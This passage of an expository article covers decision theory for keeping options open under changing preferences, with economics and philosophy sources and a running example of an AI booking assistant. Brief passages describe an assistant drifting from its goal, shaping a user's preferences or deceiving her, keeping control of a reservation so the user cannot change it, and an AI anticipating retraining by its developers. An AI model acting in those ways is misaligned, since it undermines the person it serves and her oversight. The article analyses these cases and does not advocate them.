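# Keeping options open or pursuing current objectives when preferences may change

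## What does it mean to keep options open for objectives that may change?

Keeping options open means choosing now in a way that leaves more to choose from later, usually by giving up some of what one wants today. For example, a traveller might pay more for a refundable ticket, or a firm might hold cash it could otherwise invest. The choice is simplest when the uncertainty is about something in the world, such as a price or the weather. It is harder when the objective itself may change. An objective is whatever ranks outcomes for someone at a given time, which could be a goal, a preference ordering or a numerical score. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied choices in which the objective may change.

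Suppose Dana asks a software assistant in March to book her a trip to Lisbon in June. A fixed ticket costs €180 and allows no changes. A flexible ticket costs €260 and lets her move the date or cancel for a full refund. Judged only by what she wants now, the extra €80 is wasted. But she has changed her mind about holidays before, so the assistant has to decide how much of her money to spend on preferences she may have later.

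### Whose objective changes

Dana is the principal here, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and the assistant is the agent. If she booked the trip herself, she would be both, paying to keep her own options open in case her own objective changed. An AI system can be in the same position if it expects its developers to retrain it towards a different goal.

Once the assistant books for Dana, it makes the choice, but her preferences are the ones that may change. Its job is still to serve her, so the options worth protecting are hers, and keeping its own options open can conflict with that. For example, if the assistant holds the reservation in its own account and keeps her card on file, it has plenty of room to act later, but she cannot change the ticket without it.

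The assistant may also change while Dana does not. She asked for the cheapest fare that lands before noon on Monday, and forty messages later the assistant is picking airlines for their legroom. This is goal drift, in which an AI agent departs over time from the goal its principal gave it. A refundable ticket limits the damage, but Dana has no new preference to accommodate, and the assistant needs correcting. An observer could easily mistake goal drift for a change in Dana, since either way the reservation in June no longer matches the request in March.

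### Changes that look like drift

Preference drift is change over time in what a person or agent wants, as distinct from what they believe. Suppose that by June, Dana no longer wants the flight. She may have lost her taste for cities without hearing anything new about Lisbon, which is a clear case of drift. But if she has changed her mind because the airport staff in Lisbon have called a strike for that weekend, only her beliefs have changed. She still wants a trip that will actually happen.

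Some economists have doubted that we need the second kind of change to explain anything. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could account even for addiction and fashion if people want some underlying good, which for fashion is social distinction. Nearly any change can be explained this way (Dana always wanted novelty, and cities stopped supplying it), but the list of assumed hidden wants keeps growing. The distinction matters little for the assistant, because the June flight is wrong whether or not Dana's tastes changed.

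Inconsistent choice is a separate case. On Monday Dana picks the 6 a.m. departure. On Tuesday, with the same fares, she picks the 10 a.m., and on Wednesday she goes back to the 6 a.m. She is wavering, but what she wants has not changed in any lasting way, so this does not count as drift.

Finally, the assistant may have caused the change. It has shown her beach resorts every time she opened the app, and by May she asks for one. This is influence, a change in a person's preferences that would not have occurred without the AI system. Influence counts as drift and differs from an ordinary change of taste only in its cause, though the cause may matter a great deal to how much authority the new preference deserves. If the assistant had falsely told her that every hotel in Lisbon was full, it would have changed her beliefs instead, and that would be deception.

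The flexible ticket serves Dana about equally well in all these cases, but what the assistant should do next differs. It should tell Dana about the strike and follow a real change of taste. It should ask again before acting on a passing change of mind, and it should hesitate to treat a wish that it caused as an instruction.

### How much do people's preferences change?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that preferences change with age, context and people's own actions. Adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so they give more weight to novelty and social approval, while older adults give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they judge risk, and scarcity pushes them towards immediate relief. After choosing between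 two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, and those who have put money or effort into a failing plan tend to persist with it when stopping would be better.

Much of this is not drift. Hunger passes, and the old ranking presumably returns once the person has eaten. The passage of time produces a similar reversal, in which people plan to wait for a reward while it is distant, then take the immediate alternative when the time comes. Kanwal and Tran list this as a way preferences change, but it looks more like inconsistency because it recurs. Next year Dana will again book the early flight and again regret it the night before. Kanwal and Tran's evidence on generations also needs care. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that a society's values shift as younger people, formed by different conditions, replace older ones, which can happen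 without any individual changing. Such a shift matters much less for Dana than for a principal that is an electorate or a company.

The effect of choosing on liking is also less dramatic than it first seems. According to later research that Kanwal and Tran report, it occurs mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and it works through learning and inference. Some of it may therefore be people finding out what they like. The life-stage findings are probably the best evidence that preferences really drift, but that drift is slow and matters more for careers and pensions than for a holiday three months away. Context and outside influence seem more likely causes of any change in preference over three months.

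### Menus, option value and commitment

A menu, or opportunity set, is the set of outcomes from which someone can still choose. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. They like a menu at least as much as any smaller menu inside it, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who knew exactly what she would pick could never have that strict preference, because her favourite item would already be on one of the two menus. Kreps's theorem shows that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

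Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, illustrate the idea with a diner who does not know whether she will want salad or steak tonight, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both. In the model that they use, the value of a menu $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,\max_{p\in A}U_s(p)$$

Here $s$ is a possible future taste, $\mu(s)$ is its probability, and $U_s(p)$ is how good item $p$ is for someone with that taste. A menu's value is the value of its best item for each taste, averaged over the tastes. Suppose the two moods are equally likely, the right dish is worth 10, and the wrong one is worth 4. A steakhouse and a salad bar are then worth 7 each, but a restaurant that serves both steak and salad is worth 10. The difference of 3 is option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. One can use a break-even calculation to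 decide whether it justifies a longer walk to the restaurant.

An item that the diner will never pick adds nothing to this sum. Ahn and Sarver take it as an axiom that if adding an item improves a menu, there must be some chance that she chooses it. On this account, options are worth having only as a means, so a ticket with a hundred possible dates, of which Dana would only ever use two, is worth no more to her than a ticket with those two.

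Ahn and Sarver also assume that a larger menu is never worse, and they set temptation and regret aside to keep that assumption. They point to a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a tempting item can do harm even when nobody chooses it, because resisting it takes self-control. Someone who faces such temptation may want a smaller menu. Commitment means acting now to remove later choices on purpose. If Dana suspects that she will find an excuse to miss her sister's wedding, the fixed ticket is better for her, even apart from its lower price.

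When one party acts for another, the downside of flexibility depends on both of them. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) used this to explain why firms hire employees instead of contracting for each specified piece of work. In his example, an employer hires a secretary without knowing which letters he will need. The secretary has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so postponing the choice until the employer knows more benefits him greatly and puts her at little disadvantage. Dana's assistant is in the secretary's position as long as it does not care whether Dana flies on Thursday or Saturday, but if it has a stake in Thursday, it loses something by leaving her the choice.

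### Reward functions and "good enough"

AI researchers often describe step-by-step choice with a Markov decision process (MDP). For the trip, a state would record what the assistant has booked, the date and the money left. The actions would be to book, wait or cancel. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, for example that the fare rises if the assistant waits overnight. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the agent looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each state) with the highest expected total over $H$ steps:

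$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

This setup can account for option value when the uncertainty is about fares, since a state from which good outcomes remain likely has a higher expected total. But it uses the same $R$ at every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has a reward function $R_\theta$ for each of the person's possible cognitive states $\theta$, and the system's actions can alter $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The same step can then receive different scores depending on the person's cognitive state. Since $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the formalism alone does not distinguish a change in Dana's beliefs, when she hears about a strike, from a change in her preferences, when she tires of cities.

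Both models are about maximising, which means seeking the best outcome available. Satisfying an objective requires less. "Land before noon on Monday" is a condition that a flight either meets or fails, and a nine o'clock arrival meets it no better than an eleven o'clock one. Satisficing, Simon's term, is a way of searching. The decision maker sets an aspiration level, which is how good an alternative she thinks she should find, and takes the first one she finds that reaches it. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of work on the idea, uses essentially the same definition, in which the agent searches for something that meets an aspiration level and does not optimise.

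Simon bases his case for satisficing on how much the classical model of choice requires. Its maximiser must know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, and be certain how she will evaluate those consequences now and in the future. Dana cannot meet the last requirement.

Satisficing protects options to a degree. An assistant that minimises price will buy the fixed ticket even if the flexible one costs only €1 more. With a ceiling of €300, both tickets are acceptable, so the assistant could buy the flexible one. But a satisficer takes the first acceptable fare it finds, which may well be the fixed one unless the standard includes the right to cancel. The standard can also change. Simon notes that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall in harsher conditions, so after a week of cheap fares €260 may no longer seem good enough, even though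 Dana wants the trip as much as ever.

### The decision problem

By taking the flexible ticket, Dana gives up €80 but can still get a refund or switch to other dates she might actually use. It is harder to say whether the money was well spent, because that depends on which of her objectives we judge it by. If she cancels in June and goes walking in the hills, the trip could count as a failure by the objective she had in March, even though in June she is glad of the refund.

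Carroll and colleagues describe a sharper case, in which Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Her first instruction was a commitment, which the assistant has to break if it is to keep her options open. If it honours the commitment, it overrules the present Alice, who is the only one it can consult.

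They also show that the answer can depend entirely on which preferences are used to score the outcomes. In their toy example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially wants the system never to expose him, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to expose him. No policy is best under both reward functions, a condition they call normative ambiguity. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, exposing him scores higher over any run of more than two steps, because he rates the first exposure at −100 and every later one at +100. If every step is scored by his initial preferences, the system leaves him alone, unless he was a believer at the start, in which case it keeps him one.

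We can't tell from the numbers which scoring is right. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, if the conspiracy theories are replaced with exercise that Bob dreads at first, many people would side with the later Bob. Reversibility doesn't settle the question either. The system can stop at any step, and Bob then goes back to his earlier views, so no option ever closes. But only the system has these options, because Bob can't take any actions in the example.

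## When is an open option worth its cost?

The calculation is simplest if the later objective is the one that counts. Suppose an agent can commit now to a plan that yields 10 if its objective stays the same and 0 if it changes. Alternatively it can stay flexible, which costs 2 and yields 10 under whichever objective it then holds. If the chance of a change is $q$, commitment is worth $10(1-q)$ on average. Flexibility is worth 8 either way, so it pays when

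$$8 > 10(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when } q > 0.2.$$

An agent that puts the chance of a change at one in ten should commit, because 9 is more than 8. At one in three it should pay for flexibility, because commitment is then worth only 6.7. For any cost $c$, the average gain from staying flexible is $10q-c$:

| Cost of flexibility | $q=0.05$ | $q=0.2$ | $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 |
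| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −4.5 | −3 | 0 |

If the agent gives its later objective only partial weight, it needs a higher $q$ to justify the same cost.

The example favors flexibility because it assumes that the committed plan becomes worthless after a change. Often the plan would still be worth something. If it yields 7 under the new objective, flexibility saves only 3 when a change comes, and a cost of 2 is justified only if $q$ exceeds two thirds. If it yields 9, flexibility saves only 1, so it isn't worth its cost for any $q$. In general, let $L$ be how much flexibility saves the agent when its objective changes. Flexibility is worth its cost $c$ when $qL>c$, so $L$ matters as much as $q$, although people tend to argue about $q$.

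Dana's tickets show why it helps to work out $c$ and $L$ separately. The fixed ticket costs €180 whether or not she flies. The flexible one costs €260 if she flies and nothing if she cancels, so she pays the extra €80 only when she doesn't need the flexibility. If cancelling is the only possible change, the flexible ticket is cheaper on average when the chance of cancelling is above 80/260, or about 31%. If she might instead postpone the flight by a week, and could still buy another fixed ticket for €180, postponing would bring her total to €360 with fixed tickets and €260 with the flexible one. The flexible ticket is then cheaper on average only if the chance of postponing is above 80/180, or about 44%.

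### When a larger menu adds nothing

An agent can be sure that its preferences will change and still have no reason to pay for more options. Suppose Dana has three places to stay in Lisbon and may end up wanting either a lively trip or a quiet one. A flat in the old town is worth 10 to her on a lively trip and 8 on a quiet one. A hostel is worth 9 and 3, and a guesthouse in the suburbs is worth 6 and 7. Whether she prefers the hostel or the guesthouse depends on which trip she wants, but the flat is best either way. Holding all three reservations is worth no more to her than holding the flat alone, so she should not pay anything for the other two.

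Keeping the guesthouse available is worth something if there is any chance she will come to like it best. If there is a 1% chance that she will be in a mood to value it 5 more than the flat, keeping it available is worth 0.05.

A good compromise also makes flexibility less valuable. Suppose the diner who is unsure whether she will want steak or salad values a fish restaurant at 9 in either mood. She then gains only 1 by going to the place that serves both steak and salad, and she may prefer the fish restaurant because it is a shorter walk.

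### Choosing between sets of possibilities

Economic planning models usually assume that the planner can rank complete programmes for the future today and will stand by that ranking. But a government that chose its power stations in the 1950s could not have known how much weight voters would give to clean air twenty years later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans thought that a model of choice should allow for such changes. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans 1962), a discussion paper published in a book in 1964, treats a present choice as settling both what the person consumes now and the set of programmes still available later. The person then ranks these sets, and may reasonably prefer a set to the single programme in it that looks best today. Flexibility was for a while a side issue even for Koopmans, who conceded in a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that he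 had mentioned it only at the end of the study he was presenting.

Kreps worked out what such a ranking must look like if uncertainty about future tastes is to explain it. He starts with a finite set of items and a person who can rank every menu of them consistently. There are two axioms. The first is the familiar one that adding items never makes a menu worse. The second concerns additions that make no difference. Writing $\sim$ for indifference and $\cup$ for two menus combined, it requires that

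$$\text{if } A \sim A\cup B, \text{ then } A\cup C \sim A\cup B\cup C \text{ for every menu } C.$$

Suppose Dana can fly on Thursday and would pay nothing to have the option of Friday as well. The second axiom implies that she should also pay nothing for Friday if she can already choose between Thursday and Saturday. The reasoning is that Friday adds no value to Thursday only if she would never prefer it to Thursday, and having Saturday available doesn't change that.

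Kreps's theorem is that a person's ranking of menus satisfies both axioms exactly when some finite list of tastes $s$ and some numbers $u(x,s)$ reproduce it through

$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in A}u(x,s).$$

One half of the proof is short. If $A$ and $A\cup B$ have the same total, no taste can have its best item only in $B$, because that would make the total for $A\cup B$ larger. Adding $C$ to both menus therefore keeps their totals equal. The harder half constructs a list of tastes from the ranking of menus alone. The person need not be aware of any of these tastes, since the theorem shows only that she chooses *as if* she were uncertain about her tastes.

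### How much can anyone infer about the hidden tastes?

Different lists of possible tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, so Dana's ranking may not show what she is uncertain about. Suppose she is indifferent between Thursday, Friday and Saturday, prefers any two days to any one, and prefers all three to any two. Three possible tastes would explain this, each making a different day worth 1 to her and the other two worth 0. Adding up the value of the best available day under each taste, menus of one, two and three days are worth 1, 2 and 3. But she may also have three more possible tastes, each making a different day impossible for her and the other two worth 1 each. With all six tastes, the menus are worth 3, 5 and 6. The order is the same, so an observer cannot tell from her ranking whether she has three possible tastes or six.

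Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by having people rank menus that can contain lotteries as well as definite items. For example, Dana could choose between a menu with Thursday and Friday on it and one that offers Thursday for certain, a coin toss between Thursday and Friday, or a coin toss between Thursday and Saturday. With the three tastes, each menu is worth 2 and she is indifferent. With the six, the menu of definite days is worth 5 and the menu with coin tosses 4.5, so her choice now distinguishes the two cases. Dekel and colleagues proved that, with enough such comparisons, the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique. Their framework also covers people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for example because they expect temptation.

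The break-even rule requires the probability of each taste as well as the set of tastes. A taste with a 10% chance can add as much to the total as one with a 50% chance if its stakes are five times as high. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, raises this problem with earlier models and proposes studying how a person's choice of menu varies with information that an observer can also see. Ahn and Sarver use what people later pick from the menu. If Dana keeps three dates open on every trip but flies on the first one nineteen times out of twenty, her later choices are good evidence of how likely each taste is.

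Ahn and Sarver also describe people who completely overlook some of their future tastes. Someone who has never imagined wanting to cancel a holiday will set $q$ to zero and always buy the fixed ticket. An assistant that used only her estimate of $q$ would make the same mistake, so it would do better to estimate $q$ from her past bookings.

Time also makes $q$ harder to estimate. In Kreps's model people choose a menu once and an item once, but many real options require a new payment every month. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the theory to repeated choices such as how much to save, and in one version a person's current taste affects which taste she is likely to have next. Suppose the cost of 2 is spread over four months, and the objective has a 5.4% chance of changing each month. If changes are permanent, the chance that the final objective differs from the present one is 20%,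 which is the break-even point. If the objective can also change back, with the same 5.4% chance each month, the chance is only about 18%, and the agent should commit. A taste that may change back therefore justifies spending less on flexibility than one that changes permanently, even if the monthly risk is the same.

### Waiting for information

Another reason to delay, unrelated to tastes, is that better information may arrive later about what a project would destroy. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that are hard or impossible to undo, such as flooding a valley or clearing a wilderness. Arrow and Fisher argued that a planner who simply compares expected benefits will be too quick to develop the land. She leaves out *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to act on later information if the land has not yet been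 developed.

Suppose a dam is worth 10 if the valley is ordinary, which has a 60% chance, and −10 if it holds something precious. Building now is worth 2 on average, so a simple comparison favours building. Waiting a year reduces the payoff by 1. If the planner learns nothing in that year, she will build anyway and end up with 1 on average instead of 2. But if a survey shows which kind of valley it is, she will build only if it is ordinary, and waiting is worth $0.6\times10-1=5$. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the survey and waiting without it, which is 4. This is more than the 1 lost by delaying, so she should wait.

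The arithmetic for news about the world is nearly the same as for a change of taste, and one can even read Kreps's states as pieces of news. Someone who saw Dana buy a flexible ticket could not tell whether she was worried about a strike or about no longer liking cities. Nehring (1999) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one model, in which events in the world determine which menu a person gets, and she may still be unsure what she will want from it.

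The two reasons differ in whether the present objective is enough to justify waiting. The planner wants the same thing before and after the survey. If she had known the results at the start, she would have made the same choice then, so waiting is worthwhile by her present objective alone. If Dana loses interest in cities, she might not have agreed in March that the walking holiday was better, however much she had been told about it. Paying for that flexibility makes sense only if her later preference deserves some weight.

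They also call for different actions. A planner who can commission the survey today need not wait for it, but there is usually no way to find out next year's tastes in advance. When people can learn only by acting, delay has no quasi-option value. If Dana can find out whether she likes Lisbon only by going there, postponing the trip teaches her nothing, and a short first visit would be a better way to keep her options open.

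### Do people pay too much to keep doors open?

People may keep options open without doing a calculation like this. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested whether people value an option more when it is about to disappear. Players of a computer game had three doors and, in most versions, 100 clicks. Clicking a door opened the room behind it, and each click inside the room paid a random amount, usually a few cents. Changing rooms used a click, so the player missed one payment. All three doors stayed available for some players, but for others each click shrank the doors of the two rooms they were not in by a fifteenth of their full width. One click on a shrinking door restored it, but a door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

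The first experiment had 157 players, and every room paid 3¢ a click on average. Players with shrinking doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 times for players with permanent doors. They earned 14% less than someone who stayed in one room would have, and players with permanent doors earned 8% less. But the players could not know in advance that the rooms were equally good, so they had good reason to look around. Shin and Ariely accept that these losses alone do not show irrationality.

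Shin and Ariely's second experiment, with 105 players and 50 clicks, is better evidence of a mistake. Some players got a full practice round. Others learned beforehand that all three rooms had the same average payoff, so someone who only wanted money would gain nothing from having the third room. Shrinking doors still led to more switching, and Shin and Ariely found no sign that the extra information weakened the effect. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 clicks, while those with shrinking doors kept going back to it until about click 27. Some players entered another room, clicked once and went back, using three clicks to get one more sample. This was rare, but players with shrinking doors did it about five times as often as those with permanent doors.

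In the third experiment, with 86 players, some paid an extra 3¢ each time they changed rooms. Across both kinds of door, the fee lowered the average from 10.8 switches to 6.65, a drop just short of statistical significance. Players with shrinking doors still switched far more than the others. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of switching, but the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10¢ a click. If that figure is right, the fee raised the cost by less than a third, which makes the players' weak response to it less surprising.

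The last experiment gave the rooms different average payoffs (2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢) and let some players bring back a vanished door. One group could do this for free, so they could return to any room for the usual one click, just as if the doors were permanent. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for those who could lose a door for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike watching an option disappear, even when they lose no flexibility. That seems plausible, but the experiment divided only 91 people among five conditions, so the lack of a clear difference between 10.4 and 12.8 is weak evidence that flexibility played no part.

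Two further studies found the main effect again, and both make it look more sensible. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. People again switched more when doors could vanish. When all the rooms gave the same average number of points, people kept four to six of them available to the end. When the averages were 1, 3 and 5 points, they kept only one to three. People apparently give up poor options fairly easily once they can see that they are poor. The differences between rooms in Shin and Ariely's last experiment were smaller, and the random payments would have made them hard to notice. Ejova and colleagues' figures are rough, though, because each condition had only eight people.

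Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, dispute that the behaviour is irrational. They point out that switching between options makes sense when an option runs down with use, as a patch of berries does, but less sense when it improves with use, as a language does. They told 63 students, who played in three imaginary casinos, that the slot machines in one would pay less the longer they stayed, those in another would pay more, and those in the third would pay the same. In fact, the casinos did not differ in this way. Students switched most where they expected payouts to fall, and the threat of losing a room also had its largest effect there.

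People's expectations clearly matter, and Shin and Ariely's players may have had some of the same ones. But the threat of losing a room also increased switching in the casino that the students believed to be stable, from 5.5 to 8.9 switches. Across the three casinos combined, students who could lose a room were no better at finding the best-paying room. In the stable casino, the extra switches therefore probably gained them nothing and left them with 3.6% fewer paid plays. Switching more was a mistake, but a much smaller one than the original study suggests.

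People may be drawn to extra options even when those options are worthless. In 2003, Bown and colleagues asked people to choose between going one way to a single nightclub and going the other way to two. According to *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #595*, one of the paired clubs charged more than its neighbour for the same enjoyment, so it added nothing better to choose. People were still more likely to pick a club when it was paired with this worse one. Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, recommended a plan for repeating the study, so the finding should be treated as provisional.

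The players in the door games wanted money throughout, so their objective never changed. This makes it hard to infer option value from what people will pay. Using Kreps's theorem, we would attribute a player's spending on a third door to a hidden taste for the third room, but she may simply have disliked seeing the door shrink. Similarly, if Dana buys the flexible ticket because the booking page warns that only two are left, her purchase is weak evidence of how likely she is to change her mind. Her assistant could better estimate that by counting how often she has moved or cancelled a trip before.

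## Should an agent give weight to objectives it does not yet hold?

The break-even calculations so far measure success by whichever objective the agent ends up with. In the original example, the right plan yields 10, and keeping options open reduces that by 2. If the agent's objective changes, the committed plan yields nothing by the new objective but still yields 10 by today's. The flexible plan yields nothing by today's objective, because the agent will have switched to pursuing the new one. An agent that cares about this can give its later objective a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and today's objective the remaining $1-w$.

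If the objective changes, commitment is then worth $10(1-w)$ and flexibility $10w-2$. If it stays the same, commitment is ahead by 2. Averaged over both cases, flexibility wins when $10q(2w-1)>2$. For any gain $G$ from pursuing the right objective and any cost $c$, the condition is

$$q(2w-1)>\frac{c}{G}.$$

At $w=1$ the agent should pay for flexibility once the chance of a change is above 0.2, as before. At $w=0.75$ the threshold doubles to 0.4. At 0.6 the agent has no reason to pay even if a change is certain, and at 0.5 one objective loses exactly what the other gains, so flexibility is worth nothing. Below 0.5 it does harm. The most the agent should pay for flexibility is $10q(2w-1)$, and where that figure is negative, the agent should pay up to the same amount to bind itself:

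| Weight on the later objective | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −4 |
| 0 | −1 | −4 | −8 |

Two agents can therefore agree on every payoff and on an 80% chance that their objectives will change, and still act in opposite ways. One will give up as much as 4 units of payoff to keep its options open, while the other will give up the same amount to close them. More evidence that the change is coming makes both willing to give up more.

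As with the fish restaurant, a compromise may be better than either course. If the compromise is worth 7 under either objective, then with $w=0.5$ and an 80% chance of change, it beats both commitment (worth 6) and flexibility (worth 4).

### Do the two objectives share a scale?

Averaging the scores requires the strong assumption that ten points under one objective matter as much as ten under the other. A utility function represents someone's preferences, including those among gambles, and it represents them equally well if we triple all its numbers. Tripling the scores under the later objective therefore doesn't change how the agent will behave once it holds that objective. But it does change what the agent does before then. At $w=0.5$, where flexibility was never worth choosing, the agent now chooses it whenever $q$ exceeds 0.25. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has criticised averaging across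 a person's changing preferences on these grounds.

One fix is to score the outcomes under each objective from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. But this gives weak preferences as much weight as strong ones. If by June Dana hardly cares where she goes, her slight preference for the beach would count as much as her strong wish in March to see Lisbon.

It seems better to look for something whose importance to Dana has stayed the same. If a sleepless night is as bad for her in June as it was in March, we can measure both wishes in sleepless nights. Perhaps in March she would have put up with four of them to go to Lisbon instead of the beach, and in June she would put up with only one to go to the beach instead of Lisbon. If she has only stopped liking cities, we can reasonably assume that a sleepless night is equally bad at both times, though her choices can't prove it. The assumption gets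 harder to defend as more of her values change. When developers replace an AI system's reward function with another, there may be nothing of constant importance on which to base the comparison.

### Planning against a later self

Economists first studied changing objectives as a threat to a person's plans. In 1955 Robert Strotz described someone whose plans fail because of how she discounts the future. Suppose she divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. On Monday she can plan to take a reward of 5 on Thursday or 8 on Friday. Thursday's reward is worth 5/4, or 1.25, to her and Friday's is worth 8/5, or 1.6, so she plans to wait for Friday. But on Thursday the 5 is available immediately and worth 5, while the 8 is a day away and worth 8/2, or 4, so she takes the 5.

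If she sees this coming, she can precommit, for example by asking a friend to withhold Thursday's reward. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Either way, she has to predict her Thursday preference accurately, even though she gives it no weight. An agent with $w=0$ needs to forecast its later objectives as much as an agent with $w=1$ does.

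In 1976 Peter Hammond discussed a lasting change in preferences, rather than a recurring reversal, using the example of a potential addict. She would most like to try a drug once and stop, would next prefer to abstain, and would least like to become addicted. But after trying it, she will prefer to continue. A naive planner tries the drug, intending to stop, and ends up addicted, the outcome she ranked last. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would continue, so she abstains.

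Now suppose only one dose exists. The sophisticated planner can safely try it, so she does. Her choice between trying the drug and abstaining thus depends on whether she could continue taking it, an outcome she never chooses, and no single ranking of the three outcomes can explain that. She is also better off without the option of continuing, which Kreps's first axiom rules out.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, published in 2001, includes the cost of self-control in the value of a menu $A$:

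$$V(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

Here $u(x)$ is how good an item is in the person's considered view, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is when she has to choose. Suppose Dana gives her sister's wedding a $u$ of 10 and a $v$ of 0, and staying at home a $u$ of 4 and a $v$ of 3. With a fixed ticket that makes her go, she gets 10. With a flexible ticket she still goes, because $u + v$ is 10 for the wedding and 7 for staying at home, but resisting the temptation takes away 3 and leaves her with 7. If staying at home had a $v$ of 8, she would give in and end up with 4.

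So Dana may buy the fixed ticket even if she wants to attend the wedding the whole time. An assistant that saw her pay to remove an option could not conclude either that she expects her objective to change or that she gives little weight to her later wishes.

### Do past and future desires count?

Strotz, Hammond, and Gul and Pesendorfer all help the planner do well according to the ranking she starts with. That is easy to accept for the addict. If we gave her later objective full weight, we would have to conclude that the drug worked out well, since she ends up with what she then wants most. But someone who comes to love a job she took reluctantly also ends up with what she then wants, and few people would say she should have guarded against that change. In both cases the ranking changes after a choice, so we can't tell from the sequence of rankings alone which change to resist.

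In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considers past desires. A man once wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on its lasting. He has since lost it, and most people would say he has no reason to write poems for his younger self's sake. But if a desire stops counting when he loses it, we need to explain why a future desire should count before he has it.

An agent has good reason to give weight to future desires about its own experience, because it will have to live with the results. If Dana books a city break for a later self who wants the beach, that later self has to spend the week in the city. This reason is much weaker for objectives that concern other people or the state of the world, because the agent may never experience the outcome.

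Parfit also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Suppose Dana wants to swim on Saturday only if she still feels like it then. If the wish goes, missing the swim is no loss even by her present objective. A plan that commits her to swimming is then worthless by both objectives after a change, and flexibility is the better choice when $qw>c/G$. In the original example with $w=0.5$, this means $q$ must exceed 0.4. If the desire is unconditional, flexibility is never the better choice at that weight. It is therefore worth establishing whether the present objective still applies after the agent stops holding it before arguing about how much weight the later one deserves.

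Parfit's best-known example involves a desire that is plainly unconditional. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit a large estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. His wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant, who was also told in advance to ignore a later instruction. But she has more reason to keep her promise than the assistant has to refuse the order, because revoking the document would mainly affect the peasants, while the fast food would mainly affect Alice herself.

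### Experiences that change the chooser

Sometimes a choice changes the chooser's objective, and the chooser can't tell in advance what the change will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that becoming a parent is such a choice. She thinks people can learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents, and that becoming a parent changes what they care about most. If the value of being a parent depends on what it is like, someone without children can't assign a value to it.

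Paul's problem concerns $G$ in the weighted formula. A woman might be certain that motherhood will change her and be willing to defer completely to the mother she would become, but still have no estimate of how good that mother would find her life.

A prospective parent can use other people's experience to estimate how she would rate her life after having a child. If 60% of parents who resembled her beforehand rate their lives at 10 and the rest at 2, her best estimate is 6.8. Paul replies that such averages are too coarse to predict how a particular person will find parenthood. She also thinks that a choice made this way would not be authentic, because the chooser could not imagine what the outcome would be like for her. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover who one would become. That choice seems inauthentic by the same standard, since the chooser still can't imagine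 her new self.

People can sometimes make a decision without knowing how they will value every part of the outcome. In 2018, the philosophers Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed that people give each consideration a weight and check whether the unknown one could change the result. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood is like, which she doesn't yet know. Her partner wants a child, and the money is neutral. Even if the experience counts entirely against having a child, the totals are 0.575 for and 0.425 against. However, the result depends on the weights, and parenthood may change those too. Reuter and Messerli found that parents' weights were similar to those of people without children, which is some reassurance.

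### Treating one person as many selves

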